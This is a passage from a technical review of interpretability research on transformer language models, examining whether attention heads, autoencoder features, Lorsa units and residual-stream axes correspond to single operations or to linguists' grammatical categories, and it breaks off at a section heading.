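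### Shared operations and unrelated jobs

A head can therefore serve two relations either because both use the same operation or because the head performs separate, unrelated operations.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) give a good example of a shared operation in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads, two tasks. The first, called indirect object identification, used sentences like those about Mary and John. The second described a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of the pencil. To find the most important heads, they replaced heads' activity with activity from altered prompts. They looked first for the heads that mattered most for the answer, then for the heads that mattered most for those heads. Of the 32 most important heads for either task, 25 (78%) were important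 for both.

Largely the same heads produced the final answer in both tasks. They attended to names in one task and colours in the other, and promoted the word they attended to. The tasks differed in how the model chose which word to copy. For names, three heads signalled which name to ignore, while for colours, three other heads passed on which object the question was about. "Indirect object heads" would be too narrow a name for the copying heads, because they also copy colours, but an ablation test on the name task alone would have supported it.

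Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the shared heads work together in the same way. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colours right, but accuracy rose to 93.7% when they adjusted four heads so that this part of the model behaved as it does with names. The later heads also responded as expected from the name task. These results make a coincidental overlap unlikely.

The result doesn't mean that tasks generally share heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the components that different tasks depend on and reports that MLP blocks make up the vast majority of the shared ones, while heads appear mainly among those specific to one task. Merullo and colleagues compared only heads, so they couldn't have seen this. An MLP block is much bigger than a head, though, so most tasks are bound to need many of the same blocks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*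 (2026) warns against assuming that components are or aren't reused in a new setting. Its two tasks both required a yes-or-no answer, so any overlap could come from producing the answer rather than the reasoning before it. The overlap between the name and colour tasks could likewise come from their shared last step, copying a word from the prompt.

Ablating a whole head can't distinguish a shared operation from unrelated jobs, because it harms both relations either way. A researcher has to look at how the head handles each relation:

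| Observation | One shared operation | Unrelated jobs |
|---|---|---|
| rule linking what the head reads to what it writes | the same for both relations | different for each |
| the head's queries, keys and outputs | overlap between relations | form separate groups |
| disabling only the part of the head used for one relation | harms both relations | harms only that one |

If some BERT heads find the main word of a phrase, they should use similar queries and keys for determiners and adjectives, and it should be hard to remove a head's ability to handle one without damaging its ability to handle the other.

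Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, made the comparison in the second row for heads in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. One head was already known to help track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also linked the two tokens of years, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most, the three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The years and long words were separate even though, in both cases, the head links pieces of something that the model's vocabulary has split. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head has several unrelated jobs.

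By contrast, another head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. Researchers had previously found that this head selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but it also helped to label the sentiment of a text and to identify speakers in a dialogue. In the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, its OV circuit always copied content from the token the head attended to. Its QK circuit matched a place where the model was about to repeat something with the place where that content was stored. Features for "correct answer" and for other relevant content pointed in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. For the other head's years behaviour, however, the features that ended up closest together were all about years.

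Luger and colleagues think the second head probably has a single job. Their plots can show a separation between behaviours that doesn't affect attention, or miss one that appears only along directions not plotted. As a stronger test of the first head, they suggest splitting it into three heads with one behaviour each and checking that the three together reproduce the original.

A head can do two completely independent jobs. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trained small transformers on artificial sequences generated by several independent processes. The models kept information about each process in a separate part of the residual stream, but some heads contributed to several processes. Accurate prediction only requires the heads' combined output to be right, so the computation can be split among them in many ways.

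### Autoencoder features as evidence

No later study seems to have repeated Kissane and colleagues' count for every head in a model. But several studies have questioned the features it relies on, and one of the main problems would make the estimate too high.

A feature in this kind of autoencoder always writes in a single direction. Luger and colleagues point out that an operation such as copying or succession needs many output directions, one for each word it might promote, so the autoencoder splits it into many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this word comes next by induction". An annotator can easily group these because induction is well known, but the fragments of a less familiar operation may look unrelated. The answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 might well have counted as a head with several jobs, because its features for multiple-choice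 answers, sentiment and dialogue have no obvious connection until one looks at the QK circuit.

Autoencoders can split even a single output direction into several features. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested more than 600 autoencoders and found pairs of features that write nearly the same thing in different contexts. In an autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M, one feature was active for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose" and "'s". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. When Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model where neither was active, both raised the score of the word "aim" by about the same amount, and their overall effects on the model's output were very similar. An annotator might count these as two jobs, but traditional grammar would group "the" and possessives together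 as determiners. In this case, the linguist's category may describe what the model writes better than the features do.

A feature may also be easy to interpret without being a real part of the model's computation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values, or allowed them to move only slightly during training. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well in tests of editing a model's behaviour. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while reproducing 71% of the variation in the data. The study used vectors from the residual stream, so the results might differ for the outputs of heads. Still, ten interpretable features are weaker evidence about a head than they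 seemed in 2024.

Descriptions based on a feature's most active examples can also be incomplete. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, trained a separate autoencoder on each head of GPT-2 small and tried to replace these descriptions with explicit rules, such as "active at 'then' if 'If' came earlier". Most features needed around 100 such rules to describe well. Some also depended on the absence of a word. For example, one feature seemed to detect the ends of web addresses but was less active if "twitter" appeared earlier, because that word drew attention away. The most active examples can't show this because they don't contain the interfering word. A feature that seems to do one job may therefore have unseen exceptions or respond to many loosely connected patterns.

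The features can still be useful despite these problems. In the task with Mary and John, Kissane and colleagues found features that distinguished a repeated name by whether it had first appeared before or after "and". They tested this without the autoencoder, by altering the prompts. Changing the names and their positions, but keeping the repeated name on the same side of "and", preserved 93% of the relevant layers' contribution to the right answer. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%. The features had pointed to a distinction that the model uses but that few people would have thought to test. Only a few of the features behind the 90% estimate have been confirmed this way.

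Evidence from methods that don't use autoencoders is mixed. *Beyond Components* (2025) split head 9.6 mathematically into independent directions and found that they had different functions, including detecting the first token of a text and picking out important names. This suggests that the head has several jobs, but heads often attend to the first token when nothing in the text is relevant to their function, so detecting it may not count as a separate job.

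Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, come closer to the opposite conclusion. They had a language model write short programs that predict a head's attention from the text alone, and chose the best program for each head. On simple children's stories, the overlap between the predicted and actual attention averaged 69% in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% in Llama-3B. They suggest heads in larger models have narrower roles. A head that one short program describes well might seem to have only one job.

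However, many of the best programs simply attend to the first token. Such a program would score 69% on any head that gives the first token about 82% of its attention, whatever the head does with the remaining 18%. The head could be using that remainder for unrelated jobs. A program can also contain several rules, and it doesn't describe what the head writes. To revise the 90% estimate properly, researchers would need to compare queries, keys and outputs across each head's behaviours, as Luger and colleagues did, for all 144 heads and with the first token left out.

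## Splitting heads into smaller attention units

Attention superposition is one possible reason why many heads might perform several unrelated operations. A model with too few heads for its operations may spread each operation over several heads and use each head for several operations. Very small models do this when researchers limit the number of heads. The evidence in language models is less direct. Units that span several heads give a more compact description of attention layers than single heads do, but the methods that find these units may also split what the model handles as a single operation.

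### Two tasks and three heads

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained one-layer attention models on a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each prompt contains example pairs of inputs x and outputs y, where y = β · x plus some noise, and β changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to predict the output for a new input x_q.

Each head compares the new input with the example inputs and takes a weighted average of the example outputs. In the trained models, a head's behaviour came down to two numbers. ω is how strongly the head favours examples that resemble the new input (or, if negative, examples that don't), and μ multiplies the average that it writes. For small ω, the head's output is approximately

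μ ȳ + μω G

Here ȳ is the plain average of the example outputs, and G is the useful part, which compares the outputs of similar and dissimilar examples. A single head can't output G without also outputting ȳ. But if one head has ω = 0.1 and μ = 5, and another has ω = −0.1 and μ = −5, the ȳ terms cancel and the G terms add up to G.

The models learned such positive and negative heads from random starting weights and predicted better than models with one head. When a model had more than two heads for one task, the heads still formed a positive and a negative group, with multipliers that added up to about zero. A task can therefore involve several heads even when the model has plenty of heads.

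If every task gets its own pair, N tasks need 2N heads. He, Pan and colleagues found that tasks had separate heads when there were enough, and that individual heads served several tasks when there weren't. The smallest case is two tasks and three heads. These invented numbers show how sharing can work if each task depends on a different part of the input:

| | ω for task 1's input | ω for task 2's input | μ for task 1's output | μ for task 2's output |
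|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +1 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Head B | −1 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Head C | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The values of ω are multiples of some small amount. For task 1, the multipliers add up to zero, so the plain average cancels, and the useful part is 1 × 3 + (−1) × (−3) + 0 = 6. Task 2's input also affects the heads, but its effect on task 1's output is 1 × 3 + 1 × (−3) + 0 = 0. Likewise, for task 2 the average cancels, the useful part is 6, and task 1's input has no effect on the output. Heads A and B therefore serve both tasks, though the tasks are unrelated. A researcher who studied only task 1 would describe A and B as opposites, while one who studied only task 2 would describe them as doing the same thing.

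Sharing has a cost. The approximation leaves out smaller terms, and the largest of these cancel in separate pairs but not in this trio. Sharing also has a limit, because two heads can't handle two tasks this way. Both plain averages would cancel only if the heads had opposite multipliers for each task, and then removing the interference would remove the useful parts as well. By this arithmetic, N tasks need at least N + 1 heads, and sharing is necessary when there are fewer than 2N. (The paper's list of contributions instead describes sharing when there are more tasks than heads but fewer than twice as many, which may have tasks and heads the wrong way round.)

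### Operations that no single head performs

The same kind of cancellation could let heads promote different words in different contexts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, describe a hypothetical model with two heads and three possible answers. Head X adds 1 to the score of A and 2 to that of B, and subtracts 2 from that of C. Head Y adds 1 to A and 2 to C, and subtracts 2 from B. Which heads are active depends on the context:

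| Right answer | Active heads | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | X | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| C | Y | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The right answer always gets the highest score. If we examined the heads separately, X would look like the head for B, Y would look like the head for C, and A would seem to have no head. Any relation score computed one head at a time would miss A.

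Chughtai and colleagues looked for a real example in factual recall, since a model probably knows more kinds of facts than it has heads. In Pythia-2.8B, they found that the heads responded too weakly to which fact the prompt asked for. Some extracted "basketball" from "Michael Jordan" even when the prompt asked for his country. Others attended to words such as "plays the sport of" and promoted many sports, regardless of the athlete. The model gave the right answer because both kinds of head promoted it.

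The researchers did find heads that several relations share, but overlapping categories may explain these better than superposition does. Head 31 in layer 13 mattered for both sports and countries. On 10,000 other factual prompts, the words it promoted most were about places, such as "locations", "cities" and "venue". The researchers suggest that it also promotes sports because words like "basketball" can begin the name of a place, as in "basketball stadium". Another head seemed to specialise in transport and consumer goods, and contributed to sports through words such as "golf" (also a car), "swimming" and "track". These explanations are tentative, because people can usually find a theme in a long list of words. But if they are right, these heads are shared because the model's categories cut across the human ones, and giving the model more heads wouldn't necessarily separate the relations.

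### Five operations in two heads

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly describe a toy model built to produce superposition. They generated five random operations, each with its own attention pattern Aᵢ and OV circuit Wᵢ, and trained a model to reproduce their combined effect with only two heads. The model learns two numbers for each operation, mᵢ, which determine how much of it goes into each head. It uses the same numbers to mix the patterns and the OV circuits. Applied to the tokens' vectors X, and before a final step that sets negative values to zero, the two heads together produce

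Σᵢ Σⱼ (mᵢ · mⱼ) Aᵢ X Wⱼ

The terms with i = j are the five operations the model needs. The others are interference, in which the model moves the content of one operation along the attention pattern of another. Interference between two operations disappears if their vectors mᵢ and mⱼ are perpendicular, but in two dimensions at most two directions can be mutually perpendicular. If the five vectors formed a regular pentagon, for example, each operation would interfere with its two neighbours at a strength of 0.31 and with the other two at −0.81.

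This is tolerable if the operations are rarely active together, and the researchers made both the attention patterns and the OV circuits very sparse. The operations in the trained model formed a pattern that closely resembled those found in earlier work on neurons in superposition. Superposition tended not to appear when the OV circuits were dense, meaning that they moved many kinds of information at once.

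Grammatical relations may meet only one of these conditions. Each relation matters at a limited number of tokens, so the attention can be sparse. But a head that copies a verb's identity to its object must be able to transmit any verb, which requires a dense OV circuit. If the toy model is a good guide, superposition is more likely for narrow operations, such as marking a noun as an object, than for broad ones, such as copying the verb's identity.

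The toy model may not be a good guide to real heads, though, because it receives the five attention patterns ready-made and can add or subtract them freely. A real head has to compute a single pattern from queries and keys, and its weights can't be negative. An earlier toy model from the same team had already proved misleading. Its correct outputs depended on both the attending and the attended token, but *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that an OV circuit has access only to the attended token. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the team later decided that the earlier model didn't quite show attention superposition.

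### Evidence from real attention layers

In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested the hypothesis on an 18-layer language model. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for one attention layer. Each feature moves one piece of information, using its own weighted mixture of the heads' attention patterns. They then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often linked seemingly unrelated words. These results made the researchers more confident that real models contain attention superposition.

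They also found signs that operations extend across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the heads of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. Any method that splits one layer at a time will miss such operations.

These comparisons show that features spanning several heads describe the layer more briefly, but that would also be true if two heads did the same job, without any shortage of heads. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the term "superposition" only for layers that spread their computations over a smaller number of heads. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, wrote that they still had no confirmed example in a real language model, and doubted that the toy models, including their own, capture something that happens in real heads. They would like to see a behaviour that is hard to understand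 from any one head but clear from a few heads together.

A head can acquire unrelated jobs even when heads aren't scarce. Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron writes in a single direction, so if it has two jobs, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write in many directions (64 in Pythia-160M), so it can keep the results of two jobs separate by itself. Relations may therefore share a head because it has spare capacity, in which case they needn't interfere with each other. This might be why larger models don't show more sharing in the MAPS results, though the comparison between model families is too rough to tell.

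### Lorsa

The most detailed attempt to separate superposed operations is Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which He, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. It replaces the heads in an attention layer with thousands of smaller units. A unit reads one direction v from earlier tokens and writes in one direction o. At position i, its activity is

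zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (xⱼ · v)

where αᵢⱼ is the unit's attention weight and xⱼ is the vector of token j. The unit then writes zᵢ o. At each position, only the units with the largest activities write anything:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| units active at each token | 64 | 128 |
| separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
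| parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

He, Wang and colleagues trained Lorsa to minimize the mean squared error between its output and the original layer's output. They used 800 million tokens for each model and no labels for what a unit should do.

The units aren't fully independent, because groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama share a QK circuit. The researchers wanted simpler QK circuits, but accuracy fell sharply when the circuits were smaller than those of the original heads. A group of units therefore looks a lot like an ordinary head, except that only some of its output directions are active at a time.

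In one test, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 12.4% when the researchers fixed its QK circuits to those of the original heads. Fixing the circuits restricts each unit to the attention pattern of one original head, so most of what Lorsa reproduces doesn't need new patterns. This result may be compatible with the large advantage that Jermyn and colleagues found for features that combine heads, because they compared the number of active features at the same error, and a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in that number.

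The remaining error looks systematic. It tends to be large on the same tokens as the error of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer, and to point in similar directions. Both methods may therefore be missing the same rare or complicated operations.

### What the units do

In Pythia-160M, He, Wang and colleagues found units that match known kinds of head, including induction, successor and acronym heads. Most of their examples are narrow, such as separate induction units for last names, abbreviations and Italian text, and other units that respond when the previous word is "can" or "could". In Llama-3.1-8B, some units attend to a topic word, such as one related to the presidency, from all the later words in the sentence.

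In Llama, narrow arithmetic units combine to identify a number. When the prompt is "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another for those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more units identify 62 in the same way. No single unit represents 36 or performs the whole operation that a person would describe as "fetch the first number".

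The researchers estimated how much each head in Pythia-160M contributes to each unit, then counted how many heads it takes to account for 90% of the unit. According to the main text, about 25% of units are spread over several heads. The figure in the appendix is higher, with about half of units coming mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more. The researchers don't explain the difference. These figures also depend on the 90% cut-off, since a unit that gets 88% of its output from one head counts as spread over two.

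Both figures are compatible with superposition, but neither establishes it. For example, an induction unit for the word "you" draws about equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which are both induction heads. The unit is narrower than either head because it handles only one word, and it spans both because both copy that word. Two heads with the same function would produce this result even if the model had plenty of heads.

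### Do the units fit human relations better?

He, Wang and colleagues didn't compare their units with annotated relations, so nobody knows whether any unit tracks subjects or objects better than the best head does. To test how easy the units are to describe, they had GPT-4o write a description of each unit and then use it to predict where the unit would be active. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoders, Lorsa did better in six, worse in three and about the same in 15. But a unit can have a simple description, such as "the previous word is 'can' or 'could'", without matching a relation.

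Many linguistic relations are unlikely to closely match a single Lorsa unit, because each unit writes in only one direction. A unit could mark a noun as an object, but it couldn't also convey which of thousands of verbs the noun belongs to. A country-to-capital head has to promote a different word for each country, so Lorsa would have to divide it among many units. For such relations, the linguist's label would describe a group of units with a shared QK circuit better than it would describe any single unit.

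Lorsa could therefore create some of the divisions it reports. Luger and colleagues criticise it for splitting copying and succession into many pieces, as sparse autoencoders do. The induction units for different kinds of words are probably an example. At least three units in layer 6 of Pythia-160M also share the description "abbreviations in parentheses".

The obvious remedy is to merge related units, but it isn't clear where to stop. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by the mixture of heads each feature used, group sizes varied smoothly, with no gap between narrow and broad groups. They had expected many small groups for narrow rules and a few large ones for behaviours like copying.

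### Newer ways to split heads

A better test of whether the divisions are real is to give a method more units and see whether it keeps dividing. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with their method, which tries to find simple parts of a model's weights such that only a few matter for any input and the rest can be removed in any combination. This discourages artificial divisions, because if the method cut one operation into many context-specific pieces, leaving several in place at once would make the output too large. When the researchers made eight times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. A comparable method for MLP layers used almost all the features it was given, however many there were.

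The parts still describe the model imperfectly. When run with only the parts that the method marked as important for each input, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did after 8% to 12% of its training. Each part reads and writes a single direction within one weight matrix, so a broad operation like copying would need many parts.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) uses a standard mathematical decomposition, rather than a trained replacement, to divide a head's attention into contributions from separate directions. In Pythia heads that help with sentences like the one about Mary and John, attention generally came to depend on fewer of these directions during training. This suggests that heads have simpler internal parts. But the directions within a head are perpendicular by construction, so they can't cleanly separate more operations than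 the head has dimensions.

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced particular attention patterns to their parts, which helps explain why several heads take part in one operation. In layer 1 of their small model, many heads attend to the previous word, though one does so most. A single query part accounts for much of this attention. Removing it greatly reduced attention to recent words in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. The heads seemed to read mostly different information from those words, although the evidence for this was weak. If so, the model may use several heads because one head can't carry all the information it needs from the previous word. Limited capacity would then spread a single operation over several heads, rather than crowd unrelated operations into one.

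Another query part comes closer to a grammatical category. It responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "exists", but usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "there is a problem" or "it is unusual". Grammarians call "there" and "it" in these sentences expletives, because they fill the subject position without referring to anything, and UD has a separate relation for them. But the part also matters for "It is mine", where "it" is an ordinary subject, and it can make a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Most of this attention comes from one head, with a smaller contribution from another, so splitting the heads isolates a recognisable operation. However, that operation depends on particular words and does not follow the grammatical distinction between expletives and ordinary subjects.

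## Grammatical categories tested against the model's own groupings

Dividing a model into its own parts shows what those parts do, but it tests only a few linguistic categories. Several recent studies instead started with dozens of grammatical phenomena, found the parts of a model that respond to each, and checked whether phenomena in the same linguistic category share those parts. The broadest of these studies measured single coordinates of the residual stream instead of attention heads. In GPT-2 XL, each token's vector has 1,600 entries, and the study counted each entry at each layer as one unit.

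### Finding units for 67 phenomena

BLiMP contains 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of its 67 phenomena. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* used it to test seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The researchers selected units for each phenomenon as follows:

1. Record the value of every unit at the last token of each sentence.
2. Ignore the sign, so that −3 counts as the same level of activity as +3.
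3. Compare each unit's activity after grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with Welch's t-test.
4. Keep the 1% of units with the highest t. In GPT-2 XL, that is 768 of 76,800.

The test statistic is

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is a unit's mean activity in one set of sentences, s² is the variance and n is the number of sentences. A unit scores highly if the two means are far apart relative to the noise. Ignoring the sign has a cost, though. A unit that is always near +2 after grammatical sentences and near −2 after ungrammatical ones would separate them perfectly and still get a t of about zero.

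To check whether the selection was reliable, the researchers split each phenomenon's sentences in half and selected units from each half. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with the 1% expected for two random sets. The researchers then repeated the procedure using only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1.03%, so the selected units aren't just ones that vary a lot across sentences in general.

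This control doesn't rule out surface cues. BLiMP generated its sentences from templates, so the ungrammatical sentences for a phenomenon may all differ from the grammatical ones in the same word or ending. Both halves of the data would contain that cue, and random labels would remove its link to grammaticality. A better check is whether the same units turn up in other benchmarks, and for subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies, the overlap was significantly above chance. These units therefore do reasonably well on the first of the four tests for a unit, which is whether it recurs across different sentences.

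The researchers then disabled the units selected from one half of the data and measured how much worse the model became at preferring the grammatical sentences in the other half. These are the average drops in accuracy:

| Intervention | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| set 0.5% of units to zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| set 1% of units to zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| set 5% of units to zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |
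| set 1% of units to an average value | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

The main comparison, 7.61 against 1.68, depends heavily on two models. The drop was 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but it averaged 3.9 in the other five models and was only 0.76 in DeepSeek. The advantage over random units also shrinks to about two points in the last row. The larger drop for random units in that row probably comes from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, since the average value is close to zero in the other five models. Gemma also has the largest effect in the main comparison.

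### Agreement holds together, but quantifiers don't

BLiMP sorts its phenomena into 12 categories taken from linguistic theory. Three of them concern agreement, where the form of one word has to match another: a verb with its subject ("the dogs are"), a determiner with its noun ("these dogs") and a reflexive pronoun with the word it refers to ("the girls saw themselves"). If the model's own groupings match these categories, phenomena in the same category should share more units with each other than with phenomena from other categories.

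Agreement clearly passed this test. On average, pairs of determiner-noun agreement phenomena shared 68.91% of their units, compared with 40.29% for pairs within subject-verb agreement and 23.10% for pairs within reflexive pronouns. Phenomena from different agreement categories shared 15% to 23%, while agreement and non-agreement phenomena shared only 6% to 8%.

Phenomena in most other categories shared far fewer units. Those within quantifiers and within irregular verb forms shared very few, even though each phenomenon on its own had a consistent set. Phenomena within ellipsis and within argument structure shared only slightly more units with each other than with phenomena in other categories. No unit responded to all 67 phenomena, and the most general one, in Gemma, responded to 52. The researchers concluded that models have no general-purpose syntax units, and that agreement is a meaningful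 category in the models while several textbook categories are not.

"Agreement" may still not be the best name for what these units share. Most English agreement concerns number, so the units might respond to a clash between singular and plural. They may also respond partly to any word that doesn't fit. In another control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with a different word of similar length and frequency, which changed the sentence's meaning but kept it grammatical. The units identified for these substitutions overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. The researchers emphasised that this is lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, but it is about twice the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar.

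Results from other languages help assess the first of these alternatives. In Russian, where adjectives match their nouns in gender and case as well as number, agreement within noun phrases was among the three most coherent categories. In Chinese, number agreement in pronouns was the most coherent category, but some other kinds of agreement didn't stand out. The researchers used only Gemma for these tests.

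Gemma's agreement units also overlapped between languages, by 9.99% for English and Russian but only 2.22% for English and Chinese, not far above chance. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. In a wider set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from zero for Tamil and Breton to 71.84% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Closely related languages also share words and endings, so similar grammar may not fully explain the overlap.

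The study didn't test whether disabling the agreement units harms agreement more than it harms other phenomena. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on much broader categories. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated how much each MLP neuron affected the answer and selected the top 0.1%. Disabling the neurons selected for one language task reduced accuracy by an average of 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks from the other domains.

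Different syntactic tasks also shared neurons in this study, which seems to conflict with the finding that most grammatical phenomena have little in common. But the two studies used different models, model parts and selection methods. They also made different comparisons, and two grammatical phenomena that differ from each other can still have more in common than either has with arithmetic.

### The part that attention plays

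Agreement is the most coherent category, but it may be a poor place to look for specialised heads because it draws mainly on MLP units. In the agreement study, attention units dominated for filler-gap dependencies, for binding (the rules for what a word like "himself" can refer to), and for the licensing of words like "any" and "ever", which normally need a negation, a question or something similar earlier in the sentence.

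Agreement still requires attention, because only attention moves information between tokens, so some head has to bring the subject's number to the verb. That transfer may take few units, with most of the computation that depends on it happening in the MLP layers. A head could therefore be essential to agreement even though most of the units that respond to a violation are elsewhere.

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) looked for the heads behind two of the categories that rely on attention. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the word "who" is the filler, and the missing object after "liked" is the gap. If "that" replaces "who", the sentence needs an object such as "her". They used activation patching to swap a head's output between the two versions and measured how much this shifted the model's prediction between ending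 the sentence and supplying an object. They repeated this for seven constructions, including relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared".

In Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads, the same few heads mattered across the constructions, particularly heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2. A control task about capital cities showed a different pattern. The researchers also tested eight contexts that license "any" or "ever", such as negation, questions and conditionals. The important components varied between these contexts, so the model seems to handle them in several ways, whereas linguists have tried to explain them by one common property.

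The model seems to treat filler-gap dependencies as a single category, but it doesn't seem to treat the licensing of *any* as one. However, the three heads don't seem to be specific to filler-gap dependencies. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by up to 1.5, accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap sentences improved or stayed the same, but it also improved for binding, quantifiers and the licensing of *any*. Agreement improved only where another phrase came between subject and verb, as in "the key to the cabinets is". Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these heads may track hierarchical structure more generally. The linguistic category may cover only part of what the heads do, as with single dependencies, which fit heads less well than chains of dependencies.

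### Why rotate the coordinates?

Counting shared units makes sense only if individual units represent something on their own. A model could instead store grammaticality as a direction that spans many units, and then no single unit would represent it. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether individual units are meaningful by rotating the coordinate system in which each unit is an axis.

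Here is an invented model with two units. The first depends on whether a sentence is grammatical and the second on whether it is short. The last two columns describe the same four points after a rotation of the axes by 45 degrees:

| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Rotated axis 1 | Rotated axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical, short | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| grammatical, long | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
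| ungrammatical, short | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| ungrammatical, long | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The rotation keeps all the distances between sentences, and a probe that can combine both axes works equally well before and after. But the best single axis now has a correlation of 0.71 with grammaticality, compared with 1 for unit 1 before the rotation. If the original axes were arbitrary, a random rotation would make no difference on average, because the original axes would also be a random choice.

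de Varda and colleagues applied this test to 12 models from six families. For each linguistic feature, they found the axis with the strongest correlation on one set of examples and measured its correlation on another set. They compared the original axes with random rotations, and with a rotation that they had trained to fit the feature as well as possible:

| Feature | Advantage of original axes over random ones | Models with an advantage | Correlation with best rotation |
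|---|---|---|---|
| grammaticality (12 BLiMP phenomena) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| membership of a broader class (caterpillars, insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The original axes are therefore not arbitrary. They also matched other models' axes and human brain responses to the same sentences slightly better than random axes did. Among the BLiMP phenomena, the advantage seemed larger for agreement and irregular forms than for binding or quantifiers.

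For grammaticality, though, the original axes have only a tiny advantage over random ones. If a random axis had a correlation of 0.300, an original one would have 0.318, and would account for 10% of the variation instead of 9%. The best rotation accounts for about 61%. The advantage appeared in all 12 models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value of about 0.0005 doesn't measure its size. With 12 models, the researchers' significance test gives this value, its lowest possible, whenever all the differences point the same way.

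The original axes consistently fell well short of the best rotation, and a single rotation fitted to all the features at once did about as well as separate rotations for each. Most of the information that matches linguists' categories is therefore in the model's vectors but doesn't line up with individual units, which is why de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

The axes could also be special for reasons unrelated to language. In Pythia models, their advantage in matching another model's axes was close to zero before training and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suspect that this advantage comes partly from Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts the size of each weight's update separately and so treats the original coordinates differently from diagonal directions.

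The agreement results still hold, because units chosen from partly meaningful axes can reveal shared processing. The negative results are less secure, because two phenomena could share a diagonal direction but have few top units in common. The agreement study acknowledges this limitation.

None of this settles whether heads are natural units. The boundaries between heads don't depend on the choice of axes for the residual stream. If a researcher rotated the stream and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it, each head would still attend to the same tokens and pass on the same information, apart from complications in the model's scaling steps.

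### A direction that many phenomena share

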